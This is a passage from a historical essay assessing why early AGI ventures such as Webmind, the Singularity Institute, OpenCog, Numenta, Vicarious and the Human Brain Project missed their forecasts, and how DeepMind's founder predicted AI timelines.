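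By early 1999 technology shares were rising, and the company's investors wanted to put in more money than the founders wanted to take. Andy Siciliano, a former head of foreign exchange at the Swiss bank UBS, became chief executive and invested his own money, and his associates then invested too. The company grew from about 50 people that spring to 130, including 60 in Brazil. At most 45 to 50 employees were building the AI itself. The staff included Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind.

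According to Goertzel, a few of the investors understood the project, but most invested because the team seemed clever and the internet boom was at its height. A partner at the Chicago firm told prospective investors that this was "the best cocktail party investment you'll ever see", because either the company would make them rich or they would have a good story about a swindle. When asked whether the software would work, another investor wondered what "work" meant and was sure it would do something interesting. Goertzel compared the investors to 1960s record executives who signed rock bands whose music sounded like noise to them.

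If investors could not judge the technology, neither their funding nor their later refusal to pay was evidence of whether it worked. The company attracted money when people were buying technology shares and lost it when they were selling, which had little to do with the program's abilities.

A financier could have checked only the trading results. In *WebMind*, an early company paper, Goertzel reported how often a trading program correctly predicted whether a market would rise or fall, with and without Webmind's analysis of the news.

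| Market | Correct with news | Correct without news | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurodollar futures | 81.3% | 53.5% | 27.8 |
| Dow Jones index | 90.0% | 63.5% | 26.5 |
| Yen futures | 83.3% | 59.0% | 24.3 |
| Cocoa futures | 82.5% | 60.9% | 21.6 |
| US Treasury bond futures | 68.2% | 53.7% | 14.5 |

These figures are too good to be a fair guide to real trading. Anyone who could predict the Dow correctly nine times in ten could soon have made enough money from trading to do without investors. The profits came from simulated trades over one year, and in a trade-press report from about the end of 1998, Rogers described the trading models as "optimized". If the company tuned the models on the same year it used to test them, the high scores would be weak evidence that they could predict the market, because a model with enough adjustable numbers can fit any past year.

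Goertzel maintained that the market predictor worked, and the company said it was making money for a small hedge fund in 2001. He found the predictor nearly impossible to sell because buyers had met too many frauds and too many clever people who had fooled themselves. The team later found that a simpler program could make the predictions without the full AI engine, so even accurate predictions would not have shown that the engine could think.

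### Almost there

Goertzel began programming Webmind in April 1997. Rogers reported in 1998 that it would be ready for commercial use by the end of January. In April 1999, a company press release promised version 1.0 by the end of that year (Intelligenesis, 1999). When the company, by then named Webmind Inc., announced its closure, it said the engine would be completed in mid-2002 and was meant to display true human-level intelligence. Fewer than half of the AI staff then carried on as the Real AI Institute, a nonprofit that asked the public for donations and set its own target date.

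| When | What they expected | What they had to show | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the end of 1998 | Commercial use by the end of January | Simulated trades | Rogers |
| April 1999 | Version 1.0 by the end of 1999 | Simulated trades and an early set of modules | Intelligenesis |
| During 1999 | Real intelligence "just around the corner" | Modules that were beginning to work together | Goertzel |
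| Late 2000 | Engineering basically done, teaching about to start | Nearly all the code, but no version with every module running together | Goertzel |
| April 2001 | Three-quarters finished, complete in mid-2002 | Version 0.5, far too slow to teach | Goertzel, Webmind Inc. |
| Mid-2001 | A "baby" mind on the web by the end of March 2002 | About a third of the core rewritten | Real AI Institute |

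The promises were for different things, since Version 1.0 in 1999 was partly a commercial release, whereas the engine due in 2002 was supposed to match a person. Even so, the company's estimate of the time it still needed grew from eight months in April 1999 to about fifteen in April 2001.

Each claim that Webmind was almost finished came just before somebody discovered a large new task. In 1999 the growing number of agents strained the software so badly that the team rewrote the core from scratch, a job that lasted into 2000. The team then realised that it had designed a mind that could think but not develop, so it added the infant and its schemas. In June 2000 Sherwood said Webmind was still in its infancy. By the end of that year Goertzel felt the design was complete, because he could go through any psychology textbook and explain how Webmind accounted for every aspect of the mind in it.

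This tests only whether the design includes the necessary parts. To find out whether Webmind's memory or reasoning was any good, the team had to run the program on tasks and record how well it did. Goertzel wrote that they had no intelligence test for Webmind, and that nobody could make one until there were many intelligent programs of the same type.

That is a reasonable objection to an IQ test, but Goertzel's own goals for version 1.0 were easier to check. They included conversing in simple English, learning what users liked, and predicting economic data from news and numbers. The team could have scored each one every few months. In his accounts, Goertzel reported scores for market prediction and document sorting, which the company sold as separate products, but none for conversation.

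So it is unclear what the three-quarters figure measured. It roughly matches the share of the planned time that had passed. April 2001 was 48 months after Goertzel started programming, and mid-2002 would have been about 62 months after, which makes 77 per cent. He may not have calculated it that way, but a project can be three-quarters of the way through its planned time or code while the program's abilities are still close to zero.

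### Version 0.5

At the start of 2001 the team finished version 0.5, the first with all the modules working together across many machines. It had millions of nodes and billions of links, and Goertzel listed "only two small problems" with it.

The first problem was that hundreds of parameters, or adjustable numbers, controlled Webmind's behaviour. Some set how speculative its reasoning was and others how loosely it associated ideas, and the parameters affected one another. The second was that the program ran hundreds of times too slowly for anyone to teach it seriously. It also used too much memory.

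Each problem made the other worse. Suppose a program has 200 parameters, each with three possible settings. There are far too many combinations to try them all, which is the same problem that made blind search fail in the programs of the 1950s. Testing the parameters two at a time would still take 179,100 runs, because there are 19,900 pairs with nine combinations each. At an hour per run, this would take about twenty years. If the program were 300 times faster, it would take 25 days.

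Goertzel took the worry about parameters seriously. He replied that the team had tuned the modules separately, and that settings that suited a module alone were generally at least acceptable when it ran with others. But he also wrote that the system was so slow that the team had not tested all of its processes in realistic situations or in interesting combinations. His evidence therefore came from a few special cases, although emergent intelligence depended on the combinations.

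Faster computers would not have rescued the project soon. A 300-fold speed-up takes a little over eight doublings, so if computers doubled in speed every eighteen months to two years, the team would have had to wait twelve to sixteen years. They needed better software. One of the Brazilian engineers rewrote the most critical parts of the program's thinking in about 5,000 lines of C, a language that generally ran faster than Java. The whole system had more than 750,000 lines of Java, but most of the rest handled necessary chores such as communication between machines and was still useful. Goertzel expected the redesign to make the program several orders of magnitude faster.

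On 9 April he wrote that, after a brief scare, the team had found they would not need to rebuild the whole system. About two months later he was unsure whether they would adapt the old code or replace it. In an appeal from about the same time, the Real AI Institute said that the old project had got bogged down in technical problems and that "we are starting over", but still described the old system as perhaps three-quarters of the way to real AI.

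### Would more money have been enough?

The immediate cause of the collapse was the loss of an investor. In the summer of 2000 an overseas media company agreed to invest several million dollars. According to Webmind's announcement, the investor withdrew after eight months of negotiation, while the two sides were arranging the bank transfer. Goertzel writes in his essay that Siciliano's contacts then put together replacement funding, but a major part of it fell through after a minor scandal about one of the investors reached the news. By then Webmind had large debts, which deterred other investors.

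Goertzel blamed much of this on the crash in technology shares. Many internet firms that had shown interest in Webmind's products were laying off staff, and larger companies were postponing purchases. He also blamed himself and his colleagues. They had no product that was exciting and easy to sell, and for a long time they gave away weeks of consulting that customers should have paid for. He claimed that their program for sorting documents was 98 per cent accurate, compared with 40 to 60 per cent for rivals, yet it won few contracts, and he concluded that "it's the marketing, stupid".

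The crash only partly explains the weak sales. Intelligenesis signed its first commercial partnership on 7 June 2000, more than three years after its founding, so it had earned little during the boom as well. Better marketing might have kept it in business, as consulting and contracts did for Cycorp. Goertzel himself cited Cyc as proof that slow progress need not put a company out of business, though he admitted he didn't know how it had stayed funded.

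But good sales would have revealed little about the AI, because customers would mostly have been buying simpler programs that used its output. The engine was too slow to put inside most products, so it exported rules about how words and concepts were related, and the simpler programs used these rules for search and sorting. Goertzel likened the rules to an optimised thesaurus.

He wished he had raised five years of funding at the start, as companies that design new chips sometimes do. By his own description, however, a chip company can begin with a well-understood overall design. Webmind's design changed in 1999, when the team moved its attention from the framework to specialised agents, and again in 2000, when they added learning from experience. A five-year budget would have run out around 2003, and nobody could have known in 1998 what design changes it would have to pay for.

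With two more years of funding, the team could probably have made the program much faster and found workable settings for its parameters, since these were engineering problems and it had capable engineers. But nobody had yet shown that the program could learn language from a world of files, or learn useful procedures with the computing power available. More money would have paid for a proper trial of these ideas, but nothing the team had measured suggested they were likely to work.

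Goertzel told the engineers' side as a parable. A team has built the world's first rocket, except for the nosecone, when the financiers lose interest. The engineers protest that they only have to put the nosecone on. "And then what? Then you'll have to rebuild something else", the financiers reply, and the engineers admit that they might. The financiers' reply describes Webmind more accurately. Rocket engineers can measure an engine's thrust on a test stand and calculate whether it is enough to reach orbit. Webmind's developers could not make a comparable calculation, because no one knew how much of anything a mind required.

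The Real AI Institute asked for $500,000 to support two scientists and twelve engineers for a year. In his second essay, Goertzel forecast a first version within nine to 24 months if the institute got the money, and a program that could rewrite its own code a couple of years later. By June 2001 he was also seeking investors for Cognitive Bioscience, a firm that would apply Webmind's technology to genetic data and the first of several later ventures. No baby mind had been built by the end of March 2002.

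## Small companies and institutes that set out to build AGI, 2000–2022

While Webmind was running out of money, other small groups were starting on the same problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had criticised Webmind's design, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Peter Voss started Adaptive A.I., Goertzel went on to Novamente and OpenCog, and Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, started Numenta. Vicarious followed in 2010. Most of these groups were far smaller than the government programmes of the 1980s, and their founders and supporters often said that lack of money was their main obstacle.

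### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, proposed to write a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself, using each improvement to make the next until it surpassed people. A seed AI could start well below the level required for I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, which needed a machine already more intelligent than anyone. Yudkowsky's best existing example was Lenat's EURISKO, which had needed Lenat's help.

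Yudkowsky's plan had a target date of 2010, and preferably 2005. He wrote that this was a deadline rather than the most likely date, because he feared that somebody would soon use molecule-sized machines to wipe out humanity and he wanted a friendly superintelligence to exist first. In January 2001 he forecast on a mailing list that smarter-than-human AI would arrive around 2008, with a range up to 2020, and said that 2025 seemed ridiculously late.

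One reason was a new estimate of the computing power needed. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so he argued that the brain uses billions of them at once to do work that a fast chip could do one step after another. He therefore cut his estimate by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If he started from his earlier figure of 10^17 operations a second, the new estimate was 10 to 100 trillion, roughly the capacity of 10,000 to 100,000 PCs of the time. With computer speeds doubling every eighteen months, a few hundred to a few thousand PCs would have been enough by 2008, so the hardware was not absurd on his own assumptions.

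Yudkowsky's main reason was that he thought he had worked out how to build the program. A reader, Samantha Atkins, asked where the plans, the staff and the evidence were. He replied that he had said he thought he knew how to do it, not that he had written it down, raised money or hired engineers. His next step was to get tax-exempt status. In his original plan, he had called a mind too complex for any single project with a realistic budget, and had relied on a whole industry and on volunteer programmers. After the institute opened, but before anyone had started writing the program, he added a note that a private team might manage it.

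The institute produced design papers and work on a programming language called Flare, but no AI with measurable abilities. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) found that the technical work had little clear use for later AI. He admitted that he had only skimmed some of it and had picked his examples to show overconfidence. Yudkowsky's defenders point out that the institute called its dates a guess that depended heavily on funding.

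The institute survived by giving up its aim. According to MIRI, as it is now called, Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that making such a machine share human values was a separate problem, and most of the research moved to it. The institute's tax forms still gave its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" until 2006, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. MIRI now wants all AI development to stop until somebody solves the values problem. Its founders changed their minds about the danger before they had tested the design, so the case is little evidence of whether the design would have worked.

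### Adaptive A.I.

Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, expected practical AGI capabilities "in the foreseeable future" and thought that existing computers were good enough, given the right design. Because he gave no year, nobody can prove the forecast wrong.

He thought that intelligence consisted of a few general learning abilities, which higher animals already have, and that language and logic would need only modest additions to them. The program therefore contained no database of facts. It received patterns through simulated senses in a two-dimensional world and stored them, each with a tolerance for variation. If a new pattern fell within the tolerance of a stored one, the program adjusted the stored pattern. Otherwise, it added the new pattern as a separate entry. It deleted entries that proved unimportant.

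Voss planned tests that could have shown whether this worked. In one, the program would watch a simulated factory until it had learned what normal looked like. A trainer would show it examples of minor faults, and it would have to signal yellow for those and red for any other abnormality. It would scan at low resolution and have to learn to look closer when something seemed wrong. The same program would then have to learn the names of at least a hundred objects and find its way through a maze containing helpful and harmful ones. Voss acknowledged that other programs had done all of this, but his had to do it without being programmed for each task, which is a fair test of a small amount of generality.

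The only result Voss reported for his prototype was its speed. On one ordinary PC, it could process several complex patterns a second against a store of more than a million features. He later used the technology in a company that automated customer-service calls, and he was still leading an AGI project, AGi3, in 2020.

In his paper he also made a mistake that many founders shared. He complained that neural-network researchers concentrated far too much on back-propagation, a method that adjusts a network's connections by working backwards from its errors, and he wanted programs that learned continuously from experience instead. Researchers later used back-propagation to train large language models. Shane Legg, formerly of Webmind, helped write the paper's section on rival projects, and his later company, DeepMind, also relied on back-propagation.

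### Novamente and OpenCog

After Webmind closed, Goertzel planned to fund general AI with the profits of Cognitive Bioscience, his genetic-data firm, so that the work would not depend on investors' moods. He also thought molecular biology would suit an infant AI, because the data were plentiful and could be understood without human senses or common sense. In June 2001 he predicted that $1 million would make the firm profitable in about a year, and that its revenue in 2003 would be $20 million to $80 million or more.

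Novamente continued the Webmind design, with a separate upper layer that explicitly represented logical and causal relations. Voss and Legg objected that the designers had supplied much of the meaning in that layer, so it might have no connection to anything the program had experienced. They raised this issue, known as the symbol grounding problem, about Cyc too, asking whether a computer that has never encountered a cat understands a stored fact about cats. Language models have since learned to discuss cats sensibly from text alone, so the objection was weaker than it looked in 2002, at least as a limit on what programs can do.

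Novamente's most visible product was a virtual dog that learned tricks in an online world, a demonstration with no score that others could compare. In 2008 Goertzel's group released much of the software as OpenCog, so that anyone could work on it. In 2011 the project published predictions with target dates, which it missed. It is still going, although its developers have started another rewrite, as they did at Webmind. Goertzel also leads SingularityNET, a platform for sharing AI programs that uses OpenCog's technology.

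### Numenta and Vicarious

Voss had argued against copying the brain, on the grounds that engineers found it easier to build aeroplanes than to reverse-engineer birds. Hawkins took the opposite view. He thought that the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, used one learning method for sight, hearing and language, which consisted largely of predicting what would come next. Numenta's version of this method, hierarchical temporal memory (HTM), learned sequences from a stream of data and detected when its predictions failed.

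This made HTM useful for spotting faults in computer servers and other machines. Numenta published a benchmark for the task, on which its own method did best. Ernest Davis had suggested that Cycorp design its own test, as Numenta did here. But detecting unusual data is a narrow skill, and a company that designs its own test can easily favour its own method. Numenta later used what it had learned about the brain to make ordinary neural networks run faster, and moved its more ambitious research into an open-source project.

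Dileep George, a co-founder of Numenta, left to start Vicarious with Scott Phoenix. They also took ideas from the visual cortex and aimed at human-level intelligence. In 2017 their program read CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots. It solved about two-thirds of one widely used kind after learning from far fewer examples than a conventional neural network needed. People learn well from few examples, so the result supported the company's approach, though only for a small visual task.

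Vicarious was better funded than the others, raising more than $100 million from backers who included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos. Fitzgerald and colleagues listed it among the six largest AGI projects of 2020 and noted that the company explicitly rejected profit as a goal. By then it was selling software for industrial robots. Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought it in 2022 for its robotics business.

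### Was only money missing?

OpenCog has maintained that it would have come close to its 2011 predictions with a budget like DeepMind's. The claim is somewhat plausible, since neural networks also looked weak until people could afford to train large ones.

The amount of money that was supposedly missing has grown, however. In 2001 Goertzel hoped to reach a first version of real AI on $500,000 a year. *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, an essay on how to set a prior probability for AGI, cites a press report that DeepMind spent $483 million in 2018, which is nearly a thousand times as much. If a founder's budget estimate can be that far too low, it probably wasn't calculated from what the method required. Voss was more careful. He thought that matching human storage and processing would take very substantial resources, but that a modest prototype could prove the idea. By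 that standard, a lack of money doesn't explain why there was no convincing prototype.

People in the field did not expect money to make much difference either. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* describes a questionnaire that Baum and colleagues gave to 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI, most of them active AI researchers. Their median estimate for when a machine would have an even chance of passing a Turing test, in which it must pass for human in conversation, was 2040. When asked to assume $100 billion in extra funding, they changed their predictions by only a few years. (A typing error reduced the sum to $1 billion on some forms.) The sample was small, and people who attend such conferences are probably more optimistic than most. But if they had thought money was the only obstacle, they should have predicted much earlier dates with the extra funding.

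OpenCog's claim would be stronger if measurements had shown its program becoming more capable as the team added computing power or engineers. Investors could then have estimated what a larger budget would buy. Without such measurements, the best guide is the record of ventures that did have money. Cyc, Japan's Fifth Generation project and Vicarious each spent or raised at least $100 million, and none produced general intelligence. Money was clearly not enough to make those methods work, though it may still have been necessary for a better one.

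### Counting the projects before they fail

These five ventures are fairly well known, and their founders wrote a good deal about them. Baum's 2017 survey aimed to list every active AGI project, famous or not, and found 45 in 30 countries. Fitzgerald and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2020, using conference papers, web searches, suggestions from readers, the company database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub. They included projects that explicitly aimed to build AGI or worked on something that people regard as AGI. They left out groups that only did deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, unless those groups explicitly aimed at AGI, because the rest would have outnumbered the other projects on the list.

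The 2020 survey found 72 projects in 37 countries. Most of the increase came from searching harder, since 24 of the 39 projects missing from the first list had already been active in 2017. Nearly three-quarters of the 72 projects had about fifteen full-time staff or fewer, and some were one person's hobby.

| Approximate full-time staff | Projects on the 2017 list | Projects in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
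| 5 or fewer | 13 | 30 |
| 5 to 15 | 12 | 23 |
| 15 to 30 | 14 | 13 |
| 30 to 50 | 2 | 2 |
| 50 or more | 4 | 4 |

(The researchers also considered funding, publications and part-time staff, so the staff numbers are only a guide.)

Of the 45 projects on the first list, 12 (27 per cent) had gone inactive by 2020. At that rate, a little over a third would remain after ten years. The true rate was probably higher, because the researchers counted a project as active if it had published so much as a blog post in the previous three years, even if it had since disbanded.

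None of the 12 projects ended in a dramatic bankruptcy. Microsoft bought one, the Canadian company Maluuba, and dissolved it. Most of the others were university projects, such as Joscha Bach's MicroPsi, that faded away when their leaders retired or moved to other work. Webmind, by contrast, ended when its investors panicked.

A list of projects made before their outcomes are known is better evidence than a collection of famous failures, because the projects weren't chosen for having failed. We can use it to calculate a failure rate and to compare the projects that stopped with those that survived. In 2017, Baum listed DeepMind and OpenAI alongside projects that few people had heard of, and recorded the same facts about each.

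The 2020 survey also shows how a list compiled afterwards can miss projects that stopped. Fitzgerald and colleagues found 25 more projects that had been active in 2017, and only one of them had stopped. At the first list's rate, six or seven should have. The added projects were mostly small companies, which may have lasted longer than university projects for other reasons. But it is also easier to find a project that is still updating its website than one that stopped two years ago. The same bias can make technology in general look more successful than it is. *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* compares AGI with achievements such as antibiotics and the moon landing. It notes that its author chose them because they had succeeded, and cuts its cautious estimate for AGI to a third to allow for this.

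Neither survey measured progress towards AGI. A project could stay active for years without its program improving, and Cyc, OpenCog and HTM were all still on the list in 2020.

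## The Human Brain Project, 2013–2023

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, proposed to simulate the brain's tissue cell by cell, whereas Jeff Hawkins had wanted to borrow its method of learning. In *A brain in a supercomputer* (Markram, 2009), he told a TED conference in Oxford that his team could build a human brain within ten years, and that if it succeeded, it would send a hologram to talk to the audience. In 2013 the European Union made his Human Brain Project one of its first two flagship research programmes. The project ended in September 2023 without having simulated a human brain.

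Most of the project's 500 or so scientists were not trying to build an intelligent machine, so it only loosely counts as an attempt to build general AI. It belongs here because its founder expected a copied brain to think and used the growth of supercomputers to predict when that would happen.

### Blue Brain

Markram was known for recording from several connected neurons at once. In 2005 he started the Blue Brain Project with IBM to put such measurements into a computer model. He was cautious at first, and said in 2006 that the project would probably "outlive all of us", as Boston University's *Mind over matter* reported.

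The model worked roughly as follows.

1. The researchers took the shape of a real neuron, with all its branches, and divided it into about 400 compartments.

2. They specified which ion channels each compartment had, and how many. Ion channels are proteins that let electric charge through the cell's membrane, and the brain has more than 30 types.

3. The computer used known equations to work out how the voltage in every compartment would change over the next instant.

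4. When a neuron fired, the computer passed a signal across its synapses, the junctions between neurons, and the signal changed the voltage in the neurons on the other side.

5. It repeated the calculation for the next instant.

The first target was a neocortical column from a two-week-old rat. The column is a cylinder of tissue half a millimetre wide and two millimetres long, with about 10,000 neurons and 30 million synapses. Published measurements of ion channels contradicted one another, and the early simulations were useless, so the team built a robot that recorded from cells day and night, about ten times as fast as a good technician. Lehrer (2008) reported in the magazine article *Out of the Blue* that when the researchers stimulated the finished column, groups of neurons began to fire together as they do in real tissue, although nobody had programmed them to.

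This achievement changed Markram's forecast. He believed that the human cortex was made of about a million such columns, so the remaining task looked like repetition. "Now we just have to scale it up," he told Lehrer. He expected a complete rat brain within two years and a human one within ten, and he said that a correctly built brain would "do everything", including being conscious of itself.

### A date read off a hardware curve

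In 2008 Markram estimated that simulating a human brain on existing chips would use $3 billion of electricity a year, so he was relying on better machines. His 2012 *Scientific American* article, *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron*, gave the calculation behind his date. A computer that performs a few quadrillion operations a second could model a rat's 200 million neurons, and a human brain has 89 billion, or 445 times as many. The industry expected exascale computers, which would be a thousand times as fast, around 2020. Markram concluded that the first simulations of a human brain could run by the end of the decade.

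The forecast about computers was good. Frontier, the first publicly ranked exascale machine, appeared in the United States in 2022. If computing power had been the main obstacle, a simulated brain should have followed soon after.

The forecast was shaky even as a calculation about hardware. Lehrer reported that Blue Brain's first computer, at 22.8 trillion operations a second, was barely sufficient for its 10,000 neurons, or more than two billion operations a second for each. An exascale machine simulating 89 billion neurons would have about 11 million for each, some 200 times fewer. Markram may have counted on better software, or on simulations that ran more slowly than a living brain. But the date depended heavily on how much detail a simulated brain needs, which nobody knew.

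Other forecasts, including Hans Moravec's and the 2020 Biological Anchors forecast, have used the brain's computing power to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Markram's forecast was bolder in one respect, because he also claimed to know what the computer should run.

### The wiring and the settings

A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and critics objected that nobody could measure them. Markram agreed, and planned instead to discover the rules by which a brain grows its connections and have the computer apply them. In the rat column, for example, the computer let virtual neurons connect only in the ways real ones do.

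Such rules might produce a typical brain, but a person's knowledge, such as a language, depends on connections that experience has altered. Markram wrote in 2012 that the first simulations would start at some chosen age and learn from there, rather than develop as a child does. His ten-year date did not allow for the years of experience a simulated newborn would need before it could hold a conversation, or for the wiring a simulated adult would need, which nobody could measure.

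Data on the brain's wiring lagged far behind computers, as the cost of collecting it shows. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, on mapping the connections among a mouse's 70 million neurons. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and having people correct the computer's tracing would cost another $7–21 billion. A human brain has more than a thousand times as many neurons.

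The researchers also needed the right settings for each cell, such as the number of channels of each type in each compartment. Felix Schürmann, Blue Brain's project manager, told Lehrer that experiments constrained these settings closely, and that outsiders were wrong to think the team could adjust them until the output looked good. This is a fair defence of the rat column, since the team could compare the model with slices of rat brain. Ethical limits ruled out most such experiments on people. Markram intended to start from a rodent model and add human data gradually, which assumes that rats and people differ mostly in details.

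### No test of a mind

The team checked its model against slices of living rat brain, and the electrical patterns matched. A slice in a dish produces those patterns but can't find its way through a maze, so the match showed that the model resembled brain tissue but could not show how close it was to perceiving, remembering or deciding anything.

Markram did plan to test behaviour, by using the finished rat brain to control a robot rat. "If the robotic rat just bumps into walls, then we've got a problem," he told Lehrer. This was a good test, but it depended on finishing the whole rat brain, which he first expected around 2010. Kushner's *The Man Who Builds Brains*, based on an interview from about 2011, reported that Markram now expected a whole rodent brain in three years and a human one by around 2023. The 2012 article also put the decisive test last, since researchers could "judge if it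 is truly intelligent" only after connecting the finished brain to a simulated body.

Markram expected no mental abilities earlier because he thought that consciousness emerged from the whole, like a machine that suddenly flies once it runs fast enough. If he was right, a small simulation with no mental abilities would be no evidence for or against him, so until the end nobody could have told a project on course from one that would never work. The hardware curve stood in for evidence of progress because it was the only part of the plan that anybody could measure.

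### What Europe paid for

The Human Brain Project's formal promises were more modest than its founder's. In the 2010 proposal, its main goal was to "pave the way" to simulating the complete human brain. The partners also expected "genuine intelligence for robots", and wrote that they would "ultimately" compare robots run by brain models with animals and people. They set no date for either.

The grant was narrower still. According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, its first phase was to deliver six computing platforms in areas such as brain simulation, medical data and robotics. But the original grant proposal included emulating the brain's computational capabilities as a final aim.

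So the EU bought research tools, with intelligence as a distant hope. But Markram, who ran the project, kept repeating his own forecast, and most of the public heard that Europe was paying for an artificial brain. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, doubted that the project would have won the money without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". His comment is in Nature's 2023 review, which appeared in Scientific American as *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*.

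### The open letter

Neuroscientists revolted against the project within a year. In 2014 Markram and the two other members of the executive committee cut much of its research on cognitive neuroscience, which studies how the brain produces thought and behaviour. A network of 18 laboratories left the project. On 7 July, 154 European neuroscientists sent an open letter to the European Commission (Bio-IT World, *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists*, 2014). More than 800 scientists eventually signed it. They objected to both the project's management and its science, and threatened to boycott it.

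The project's board set up a committee of 27 scientists to mediate. All but two of them agreed with the critics on nearly every point, according to a 2015 report in Scientific American. According to Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015), they criticised the concentration of power in a few leaders, notably Markram, and asked the project to split the simulation into smaller, better-defined goals. The Commission's own reviewers told the project "to avoid at all costs creating unrealistic expectations", according to The Scientist's *Human Brain Project Reviewed*.

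In February 2015 the board voted to replace the executive committee with a larger body. By October Markram had stopped attending internal meetings. The project restored cognitive neuroscience and focused on shared tools and data.

The Human Brain Project arguably never tested the method behind Markram's original forecast. He had told Kushner that his timeline would start only with proper funding, of about $1 billion. The project received €607 million over ten years, €406 million of it from the EU, and he led it for less than two of those years. Blue Brain is the better test, because it remained a separate Swiss project under Markram until it closed in December 2024. *Blue Brain's Scientific Milestones*, the project's own list, includes a full-scale model of one region of the rat hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, published in 2024. Markram had first expected a model of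 the whole rat brain in 2010.

### How large the simulations became

Blue Brain's first major publication came out in 2015, ten years after the project began. It described a piece of rat brain the size of a grain of sand, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses, according to Scientific American's *Supercomputer Simulates Rat Brain Fragment*. In 2011, the team had announced a simulated slice with a million neurons, as The Bend Bulletin's *Bringing a virtual brain to life* reported. The Human Brain Project later mapped a human hippocampal region, CA1, with about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses.

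Simulations can include many more neurons if they model only the signals between cells and ignore most of what happens inside them. *The Human Brain Project*, a review of the project's achievements in The Conversation, reports that even with this simplification, the best software on the fastest supercomputers could simulate only about 1 per cent of a human brain.

| Model | Neurons | Fraction of a human brain |
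|---|---|---|
| Rat column, 2008 | 10,000 | 1 in 9 million |
| Rat cortex, published 2015 | 31,000 | 1 in 3 million |
| Rat slice, announced 2011 | 1 million | 1 in 89,000 |
| Map of human CA1 | 5 million | 1 in 18,000 |
| Whole rat brain, planned | 200 million | 1 in 445 |
| Simplified neurons, largest simulation | about 900 million | 1 in 100 |

Some neuroscientists doubted that model size was the right goal. Anne Churchland of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory said she could do her work with models of hundreds of thousands of neurons. In remarks quoted in Futurism's *Oversold Science*, she said it was not clear what she would gain from 70 billion.

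### What the project left

The project's main product was EBRAINS, an online platform with brain data, models and software that researchers anywhere can use. Its central component is a three-dimensional atlas of the human brain with maps of more than 200 areas, which helped researchers identify six previously unknown regions of the prefrontal cortex.

The fullest case for the project comes from a panel of outside experts whom the Commission asked to assess it. In *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024) credit it with more than 3,000 publications, 12 spin-off companies and lasting cooperation between neuroscientists and computer scientists. They single out the work on epilepsy, in which researchers fit a simplified whole-brain model to a patient's scans so that surgeons can estimate where the seizures begin. A French trial of the method recruited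 356 patients, and the results were still pending when the panel wrote in 2024.

The panel judged the project against the goal of building research infrastructure, and by that standard the panel's praise seems largely deserved. The Commission valued EBRAINS enough to grant it another €38 million. The panel also conceded that connecting events in single cells to behaviour, which Markram's forecast had required, was still at an early stage. Yves Frégnac, a French neuroscientist who took part in the project, told Nature, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain."

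The project also improved two computers whose circuits imitate neurons, SpiNNaker in Manchester and BrainScaleS in Heidelberg, and opened them to outside users. Both use little power and react quickly, which suits robots. But Pipa and colleagues note that industrial AI grew rapidly during the same ten years, and that most of it ran on graphics processors, ordinary chips first designed to draw images. In 2008 Markram had told Lehrer that his computer would be talking to us in ten years. By the time the European project closed, millions of people were talking to ChatGPT, which was built without copying a brain.

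## DeepMind and OpenAI: two ventures that survived

Shane Legg, who had worked at Webmind, founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman and Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who used to design computer games. They wanted to "solve intelligence". OpenAI started in San Francisco in December 2015 with much the same goal. Both survived, but many of the ventures that failed also had confident founders and rich backers.

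### Legg's forecast

Legg used to review his predictions on his blog every New Year. His post for the end of 2009, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, starts with a graph of the speed of the fastest computers over fifty years. According to Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009), a blog post that quotes much of it, Legg expected human-level AI around 2025 to 2028, with a 90 per cent chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

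Legg thought that computers performing 10^18 operations a second would be common by 2020. Henry Markram used the same trend in computing power to predict when he would have a simulated brain. Legg concluded only that computing power would stop being the obstacle, and that "the main question is whether we can find the right algorithms".

He expected those algorithms partly because neuroscientists were finding that the brain learns from reward and punishment in ways that resembled existing computer methods, known as reinforcement learning. The cortex was harder, and he doubted that neuroscientists would help much with it for at least five years. But he guessed that within ten years machine-learning researchers would have generative models, programs that learn to produce data like the data they were trained on, powerful enough to do the cortex's job.

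Al Fin objected that human intelligence is not algorithmic, so AI researchers would have no working template, and that inventions without one usually take longer. Dreyfus had said something similar in 1965. Legg's guess has held up better than this objection. Large language models, which are generative models of text, were becoming impressive by 2020, although they did not use the particular methods Legg had named, such as deep belief networks.

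On 31 December 2011 Legg left his forecast unchanged and described it as a log-normal distribution, a curve with a long tail of late dates. The most likely year was 2025 and the average was 2028. He also predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple problems, including new ones. No such system existed at the end of 2019. The nearest was DeepMind's Gato, released in 2022, a single network that played video games, captioned images, chatted poorly and stacked blocks with a robot arm, but could not hear. Legg's prediction was therefore a few years too early, a much smaller error than Simon's thirty-year miss on chess.

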